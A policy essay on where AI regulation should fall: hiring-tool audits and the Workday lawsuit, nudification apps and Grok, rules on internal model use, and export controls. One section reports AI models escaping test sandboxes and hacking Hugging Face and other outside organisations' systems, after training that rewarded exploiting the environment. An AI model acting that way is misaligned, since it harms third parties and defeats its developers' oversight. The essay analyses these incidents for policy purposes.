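The vendor's combined audit would pass the 0.8 test even though women did much worse than men at Employer A. Gerchick and colleagues found that the published audits were poor evidence about bias because of this kind of opaque pooling and missing information on applicants' race or sex. Vendors are better placed than employers to fix the model, but employers can better check how it affects their own applicants.

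The city's enforcement has also been weak, so the choice of duty-holder does not explain the whole failure. A duty on vendors would also have needed a competent regulator. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools were misrouted. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

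### Suing the vendor

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software vendor whose product many large employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley says that he applied for jobs through Workday and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software if they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, she noted the allegation that the software did not simply apply the employers' criteria but was "participating in the decision-making process". The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid gaps in liability. If only employers were liable, a vendor could sell the same biased tool to hundreds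 of them, and applicants would have to sue each one.

In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that the standard of proof for this step is low. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that, by Workday's own figure, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the relevant period. The figure doesn't show how many people were rejected or how many decisions were unfair, but it indicates how many hiring decisions one vendor's design may influence.

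On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under Californian discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants outside California who sought jobs outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged unlawful conduct at Workday's Californian headquarters. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under that law unless its customer was too. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that Lin rejected this argument because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

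Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal. The court has not decided whether the software is biased, and an employer's own strict criteria may turn out to be the main cause of a rejection. If Mobley's theory succeeds, a court could hold the vendor liable for what its software does without releasing employers from their duties.

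### Colorado's retreat and Europe's timetable

Colorado tried to prevent harm by putting duties on both the developers and the deployers of high-risk systems. Its AI Act of 2024 required them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to give their customers information about a system's risks, and deployers had to assess its effects in use. Business groups objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care", while consumer advocates wanted to keep duties that applied before an applicant had to sue.

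Colorado legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Developers must still tell deployers about a tool's uses and limits. Deployers must tell people when they use such a tool, explain decisions that go against the person affected and offer a human review. The original duties never took effect, so Colorado produced no evidence about whether dividing them between developers and deployers reduces discrimination.

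The EU's AI Act also divides duties between layers, but they begin at different times. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Most duties for high-risk uses, including hiring, begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the two later dates in July 2026, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

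For 16 months, the developer of a model inside a hiring tool has enforceable duties under the Act, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply to the company that turns the model into the tool or to the employer that uses it. The developer must tell the company what the model can and cannot do, but the Act does not yet require the company to use this information to test the tool for bias or design it for human oversight. EU laws on discrimination, data protection and medical devices still apply.

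The gap will last longer for some products. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start will generally not have to comply until its design changes significantly. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it under the old rules. It is less clear what happens if the upstream developer replaces the model but the vendor doesn't change its own software.

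## At which layer have governments tried to stop nudification apps?

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image without their consent. Many are websites that send the photograph to an image model and return the result. As with the talking teddy bear, the model's maker, the product's seller and the user are usually different parties. Governments have written rules for nearly all of them, so rules at several layers can be compared on the same harm.

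Visits to nudification tools give a rough idea of how well the rules are working. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted these visits in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* and again in *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives figures for ten leading sites, as does *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) a year later.

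| Period | Sites counted | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits | ISD |
| October 2025 | 10 leading sites | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| 2026 | 181 | Over 40 million unique visitors a month | ISD |
| October 2026 | 10 most-visited sites | Over 38 million visits, 6.3 million of them from the EU | Mantzarlis |

The two October figures are the easiest to compare, and they suggest traffic rose steeply, though the lists of sites may differ. Several new laws began to apply during that year. The rise does not prove that these laws failed, because traffic might have grown even faster without them.

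### The person who makes or shares the image

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photograph. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women similarly gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize producing such a fake and then making it available to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

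Neither law covers someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague but doesn't share it. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors there do not have to show that anyone else saw the image.

Anyone can comply with these laws by not using the tools, but the laws are hard to enforce. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out that offenders are often difficult to identify, that victims bear much of the burden of reporting, and that the tools stay online. They call such laws important but ineffective, though they do not measure how many people the laws deter. The threat of a criminal record may well stop someone who would otherwise have tried a free tool out of curiosity, and court statistics would not include such cases.

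### The platform that carries it

The Take It Down Act also requires websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The victim has to identify the image and state in good faith that they did not consent, but doesn't have to prove who made it. Free speech groups object that a platform with two days to decide will delete lawful pictures rather than check them.

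A large social network has the staff and matching software to comply. A small forum could also comply, but may ignore the request if its owner is abroad. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour rule, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The strongest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms, but most of this material is on small sites, often outside Europe.

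In late September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found results for 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The 50 include anyone "depicted in or associated with" the material. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Twenty-two members appeared on gateway sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app. A gateway site may host no fake images, so a removal duty would have nothing to cover. For 26 members, search results remained even after the authorities had seized the site.

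The traffic studies count visits rather than removals, so they cannot show whether the 48-hour rule has reduced the number of images in circulation. They do offer some evidence about what happens when a host closes. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. That October, the nudification site Clothoff had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator. This is weak evidence that users moved from MrDeepFakes to Clothoff, because MrDeepFakes displayed finished videos and Clothoff makes new images. It is better evidence that closing a host does not reduce the supply of images. A nudification site sends the image directly to its user, and platforms have nothing to remove until the user posts it.

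### The tool

The EU's ban applies to the tool itself. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. EU governments and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, as saying that people perceived a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

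The ban's wording appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers any AI system that creates or alters lifelike pictures, video, sound or similar material showing the "intimate parts" of someone who can be identified, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The exception is consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A parallel clause on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent. A provider, the company that supplies the system, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

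- Making such material is the system's "intended purpose".
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

If the rule had only the first case, a site could avoid it by calling itself a photo editor, which is the same weakness as in the American definition of a medical device. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the second case also covers general image generators and chatbots. A regulator has to show that users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images and that the safeguards fell short, but does not have to find a victim.

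The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets the state of the art as the standard for safeguards. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering outputs. A company can therefore comply at whichever layer it controls. The maker of an API wrapper, for example, can add a filter.

Open-weight models were a point of dispute. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and campaign group, wanted open-source developers who take reasonable precautions to be shielded from liability for other people's misuse. The final text partly accommodates this: under its preamble, what corrections are reasonable depends in part on how a system was released. Koever adds that anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system. This applies however little compute the modification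 takes, unlike the Commission's one-third rule for modified models, which depends on compute.

The ban also applies to deployers who use a system to make such images. But the AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. This exception probably covers most people who make fake nude images of a classmate or a former partner, so criminal law still has to deal with them.

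The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. That morning, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The other, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

Mantzarlis also uploaded a realistic AI-generated photograph to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free. Because the photograph showed nobody real, the test could not establish that the sites would do the same to an actual person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators may need a lawful way to test the sites with real photographs donated for the purpose. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. Under the preamble, tools intended for intimate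 images should collect reliable proof of consent from the person depicted, which a box ticked by the uploader hardly provides.

One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcement is starting with limited capacity. National authorities share the work with the Commission's AI Office. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, whose MEPs campaigned for the ban, reports that Austria had not yet named its authority. Koever reports that Germany's regulator had received more than 40 new posts for all its work under the AI Act. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but authorities must find the party responsible before they can collect a fine.

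### App stores, search engines and payment firms

Regulators who cannot find a site's owner can turn to the companies that bring it customers. On the day the ban began, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading. Under that Act, the Commission has to show only that these companies failed to assess and reduce the risks on their services, not that they made an illegal image. All four can comply because they can delist an app, a site or an advertiser.

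The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main way people reach these apps. The evidence for this is mixed. In November 2025 Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps specifically aimed at making nudes in Apple's or Google's stores, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. It did find nudification websites immediately through Google's search engine. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Both companies then removed some of them. The two findings are compatible if most of those apps were presented as something else, such as image generators or face-swapping tools.

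ISD measured how visitors reached the ten largest nudification websites. Just over half (52.4%) went directly to the site, 25% came from search results, 16.1% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. If search engines delisted all ten sites, the sites would immediately lose about a quarter of their visits. The loss could grow over time, because some people who now type in the address must have first found it through a search.

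Advertising is a smaller source of visitors but has still been hard to shut off. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Meta blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and has sued one advertiser. Yet Mantzarlis found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

The EU ban puts no duty on payment firms. The Austrian Greens want action from Visa and Mastercard as well as Google, and Shultz and colleagues propose that payment providers, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars all be required to check whom they serve. Civitai, a model-sharing site that needed to take payments, offers some evidence of what this might achieve. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host, Hugging Face.

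### Models and the people who make them

Hugging Face's own rules ban nonconsensual sexual images. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited the site's Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. Only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their own output. The Next Web concludes that bans on apps leave the underlying capability in place.

That criticism is only partly right about the EU ban, which covers AI "systems". A Space probably counts as a system because it has an interface, but a file of model parameters alone probably doesn't. At least two of the websites in Mantzarlis's investigation sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

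The UK has applied a criminal offence to the model itself, but only for images of child sexual abuse. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors do not need to find an image, but they must prove what someone made or adapted the model for. This suits cases where an offender has fine-tuned a model on abuse images and kept it on a computer. The offence does not cover a company whose general-purpose model can produce such images but was not built to.

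The company may not know whether its model can produce illegal images, because a successful test would create one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and child protection groups run such tests. No published figures yet show whether the offence has reduced the supply of these models.

Developers can also filter sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI did in 2022 for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image model. Many users kept using version 1.5, which they had already downloaded.

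### Grok, where one company owned every layer

With most nudification tools, regulators have to decide which company to pursue. They did not have to with Grok, because Elon Musk's xAI owned the model, the chatbot, and X, the social network where the chatbot posted its pictures. The chatbot's system prompt had caused two scandals in 2025.

From late December 2025, X users replied to other people's photographs by asking Grok to undress the people shown or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. That is roughly 190 images a minute, far too many for a system that relies on each victim to find an image and ask for its removal.

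Tech Policy Press's *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* recounts that investigations under the Digital Services Act and EU data protection law followed quickly. Authorities elsewhere used other laws.

| Authority | Law or measure | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features |
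| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | The use of people's photographs as personal data |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | X's duties to protect users from illegal content |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | The creation and distribution of the images |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporary blocks | Public access to Grok |

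AlgorithmWatch notes that X blamed its users' prompts. But the company then changed the product, and on 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. About a week later it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. None of the investigations had reached a decision by then, so X must have been responding to the threat of penalties, the blocks and the bad publicity. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in tests published in early February, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

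EU law already gave regulators strong powers against X. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said they could order a platform to change such a feature or switch it off. The gap McNamara described was therefore wider for stand-alone nudification sites, which are too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, than for the product that had caused the outcry.

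The new ban would also miss many of the pictures that Grok made. It covers only realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts. The ban would not normally cover a fake photograph of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if she found it humiliating. For images that the ban covers, the same amendment lets the Commission enforce the AI Act directly against AI built into a very large platform, as Grok is on X. The starting point is still the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

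## What is missed by rules that begin at release or at the border?

Regulators could examine Grok's pictures because X had published them. Outsiders see far less of a model that its developer uses only internally, and many legal duties begin only when the developer offers the model to others. Similarly, export controls apply when something crosses a border, but a foreign user may not need anything shipped.

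### The breaches of summer 2026

Developers test whether a model can hack by giving it practice targets in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be cut off from the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how several OpenAI models escaped a sandbox in July 2026. They got around the controls separating them from the internet, then compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, the model hub. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

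According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. OpenAI had therefore shaped the behaviour and chosen the conditions in which it did damage, without releasing the main model to anyone.

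Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Anthropic then reviewed its past test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the review covered more than 141,000 runs, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the models were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the third was a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

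These accounts come mainly from the companies themselves, although two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the OpenAI models and published a separate report. Neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the incidents are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before release. They don't show how often this happens at laboratories that haven't searched their records.

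### Does the EU AI Act apply before release?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider first makes a model available on the EU market. The Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out. The main OpenAI model in the July breach was never on the market, so the Act's duty to report serious incidents may not have applied.

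Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The Act provides at least three arguments for this view.

- **Internal use can count as use.** *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act applies to a model once a company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. For example, a developer might connect an unreleased model to the coding tools that its engineers in Dublin use every day.
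- **The preamble treats systemic risk differently.** It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties.
- **The duty to assess risk covers development.** A provider must consider systemic risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. And since the Commission counts a developer's later training as part of the same model, the Act might reach an unreleased version through the released one.

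None of these arguments is conclusive. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. The Act also expressly excludes research, testing and development before a company markets a model or puts it into service, and a test of hacking ability in a sandbox seems to fit that exclusion. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for trials a company deliberately holds outside the laboratory, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had planned to test its models on third parties' servers.

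A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* describes this exemption as narrow, and a model that also writes code for the company's products would probably not qualify. The Act can apply to a foreign company if people use its system or the system's output in the EU, but it may not cover a model used only by engineers in California on American projects.

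Andrš considers the question especially important if AI systems begin to build their successors, because much of that work would be internal. Such work would also blur the distinction between testing a model and using it, because the same model could be the subject of an experiment and write training code for the next model on the same day.

The Commission is already examining how far its powers extend. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent developers of the most advanced models formal requests for information, asking in part whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents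 insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts the tests beyond the Act, and the requests do not settle that dispute.

OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A company would have a stronger case for not reporting an incident if it involved only a model that the company had never released in any form.

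### American rules on internal use

California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. But it must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others.

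SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control over a model qualifies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. That provision excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so OpenAI's duty to report could depend on whether a hacking test was also designed to provoke deception.

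The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that sorts developers into tiers, defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Under the U.S. House text, any loss of control over a frontier model qualifies, with or without an injury. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the outside bodies that assess the largest developers would have to examine internal use as well as releases.

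The bill's most unusual provision would let the Secretary of Commerce use a two-stage emergency process to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too immediate. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days.
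2. A final order requires a written finding based on facts. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The company could challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary's power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue and whether or not it planned to release the model.

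A sandbox escape would not automatically justify an order. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will, in one of several specified ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage on that scale. The secretary could argue that a model capable of this breach might cause a much worse one, but would first have to learn of the breach. A company that sent its quarterly summary in mid-May would not have owed another until mid-August, after both of OpenAI's early warnings and the breach itself. The 72-hour report therefore matters much more than the summary for this kind of danger.

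A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their strongest models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced it on 23 July. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during structured testing, so developers might not have to report a similar one. The bill probably has this gap because it was drafted before the breach was publicly disclosed.

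### How intrusive would oversight be?

Oversight of internal use would let officials see research that a company has not published and may never turn into a product. Developers run many experiments, and having to justify each one would slow all research, including safety research. The breaches occurred during tests meant to measure a danger. If such a test can lead to a suspension order, a company has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Outside inspectors could also leak trade secrets or become targets for spies, and a government could use its power over research to punish a company it disliked.

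Enforcement would be difficult too. An internal model has no outside customers who might notice a fault and complain, and it runs in the developer's own data centre, where an official would struggle to tell one model from another without the company's help. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch wants outside auditors to watch all internal deployments and developers to keep logs of every untested model, but admits having no "great plan" for reducing the risks.

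These objections are weaker against a duty to report escapes. Such a duty doesn't require officials to read research proposals or approve experiments, and the freedom to do research has never included a right to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff already had the relevant information in May and June. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old records, which supports the call for logs.

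Reporting still depends on honesty, so employees need a safe way to contradict their employer. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent section. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but this is less useful to an engineer who fears losing a job.

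### Development for Washington, deployment for the states

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026, used a model's release to divide power between the federal government and the states. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Development meant whatever a developer did before deployment. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment, for instance through laws on companion chatbots, and could have applied general laws to AI companies. DLA Piper thought the draft could override the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois.

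The practical case for this division is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily satisfy 50 different sets of training rules. A toy company or an employer can follow local rules on how it uses the model. The sponsors also argued that people's protection from the most advanced systems should not depend on where they live.

Developers continue to train models after launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and in April 2025 released an update that made it flatter users. If the updated version was a new model, its training took place before deployment and only federal law could regulate it. If it was the same model, the training took place almost a year after deployment, and a state could regulate even the reward signals OpenAI used. The draft's definition, as DLA Piper quotes it, does not settle whether an updated model counts as a new one.

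A state could have required OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt, because the edit clearly came after deployment. But the state might not have been allowed to require OpenAI to correct the training that caused the flattery, although both repairs addressed the same behaviour in the same product.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, instead divides power mostly by subject. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits concerning those risks, and incident reporting. The table shows how both texts would apply to four possible state rules.

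| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must test every update for flattery before releasing it | Blocked if the update counts as a new model | Probably allowed, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk |
| Developers must tell the state when an update makes a chatbot harmful | Probably allowed, because the harm follows deployment | Possibly blocked, because the bill reserves reports of "safety or security incidents" |
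| Chatbots must not encourage children to harm themselves | Allowed | Allowed under an exception for protecting minors |
| Developers must publish their plans for catastrophic risks from internal use | Probably blocked | Blocked, at least if the rule is new |

Dividing by subject handles the flattering update better, because a state would not have to decide whether the update was a new model. But it creates a problem with incident reports, because the bill's wording on them is not limited to catastrophes. The word "new" also leaves it unclear whether California could keep enforcing SB 53.

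The federal duties would not fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as a new feature. Extra training that changes the model's personality may not count. Even if it did, the report would mainly concern catastrophic risks. States would therefore still be largely responsible for addressing harmful but not catastrophic changes after launch, but they could not require developers to report those changes if courts read the incident clause broadly.

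### Four ways across a border

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These rules apply to shipments of chips, but a company abroad can obtain the same capability in other ways.

| Route | What the foreign user receives | Does a rule on chip shipments apply? | Who can still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Hardware | Yes | The seller and customs officials |
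| Renting chips through the cloud | Computing time | No, if the chips stay where they are | The cloud company |
| Using a model through an app or API | Answers | No | The company that runs the model |
| Downloading an open-weight model | The model's parameters | No | Nobody, once copies have spread |

American export law covers remote access to computing power only in some cases. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated renting computing power as a service rather than an export. In guidance issued in May 2025, it made a partial exception, warning cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will train a model for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls shipments,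 but the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

The department went much further with two models. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), it told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone, treated using a hosted model as exporting it.

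That moved the trigger closer to the capability, since a foreign hacker who wants a model's help needs its answers rather than its parameters. The legal argument is harder because, although export law already covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States, a person who types a question into Claude never receives the model. The government could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, but that would more easily justify restricting those answers than restricting every use of the model, including help with a letter.

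China's commerce ministry took almost the opposite approach in its 16 October 2026 draft list of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

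Suppose a Chinese company sells a restricted model to a German hospital for summarising consultations. If the hospital sends its transcripts to servers in China, the draft does not apply. If the hospital wants to run the model on its own computers for privacy, the company would need a licence. The model and its summaries could be identical in both cases.

Whether this is a layer mismatch depends on what the rule is for. If China wants to keep valuable models from being copied, it makes sense to restrict installation abroad and leave remote access alone, because the company keeps the parameters and can cut a customer off. A foreign developer can still use the answers for distillation, however. The ministry also said it aims to prevent misuse, and here the draft has a large gap, because a fraudster can get the same help through an app, although the company running it can at least monitor requests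 and block the account.

### Where controls on open-weight models can still work

American export rules generally do not cover published software, and a licence requirement would have little effect once thousands of people had copies of a model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The best time to intervene is before a model's parameters are published, when one company still holds the only copies. The FRONTIER Act would treat releasing the parameters as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risks no later than the release. The secretary could also use the emergency power to stop a release. After publication, an order would still bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would also cover modified versions of the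 model, but it would not bind someone who downloaded a copy and worked independently.

Controls on closed models can also give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a widespread view that open models are three to six months behind the closed ones that breached Hugging Face. If so, keeping a closed model from foreign users delays their access to similar abilities by about half a year at most, unless other measures widen the gap. After the breach, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence against hacking, so restrictions on open models could also hinder that work.

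Chips remain useful as a control even after a model is public, because large operations need many of them. Take an open model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. An answer costs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A modern AI chip might manage 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, enough for about 1,500 tokens. Someone who wanted to run 10,000 agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need 500,000 tokens a second:

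500,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 333 chips

The real number would probably be higher, because moving data in and out of memory slows chips down. Few people own hundreds of such chips, so the operator would probably have to buy them from a supplier that checks export licences or rent them from a cloud company that can check its customers. The same controls would do little against someone who needs only one copy of the model, because a single agent running at 50 tokens a second would use about a thirtieth of one chip.

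## Which layer should a rule choose?

Chip controls hinder large operations more than small ones, so the right layer depends on the harm. Legal scholars have proposed several general targets for a rule: the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, a gatekeeper who can block it, the layer where the problem arises, or the use that does the damage.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

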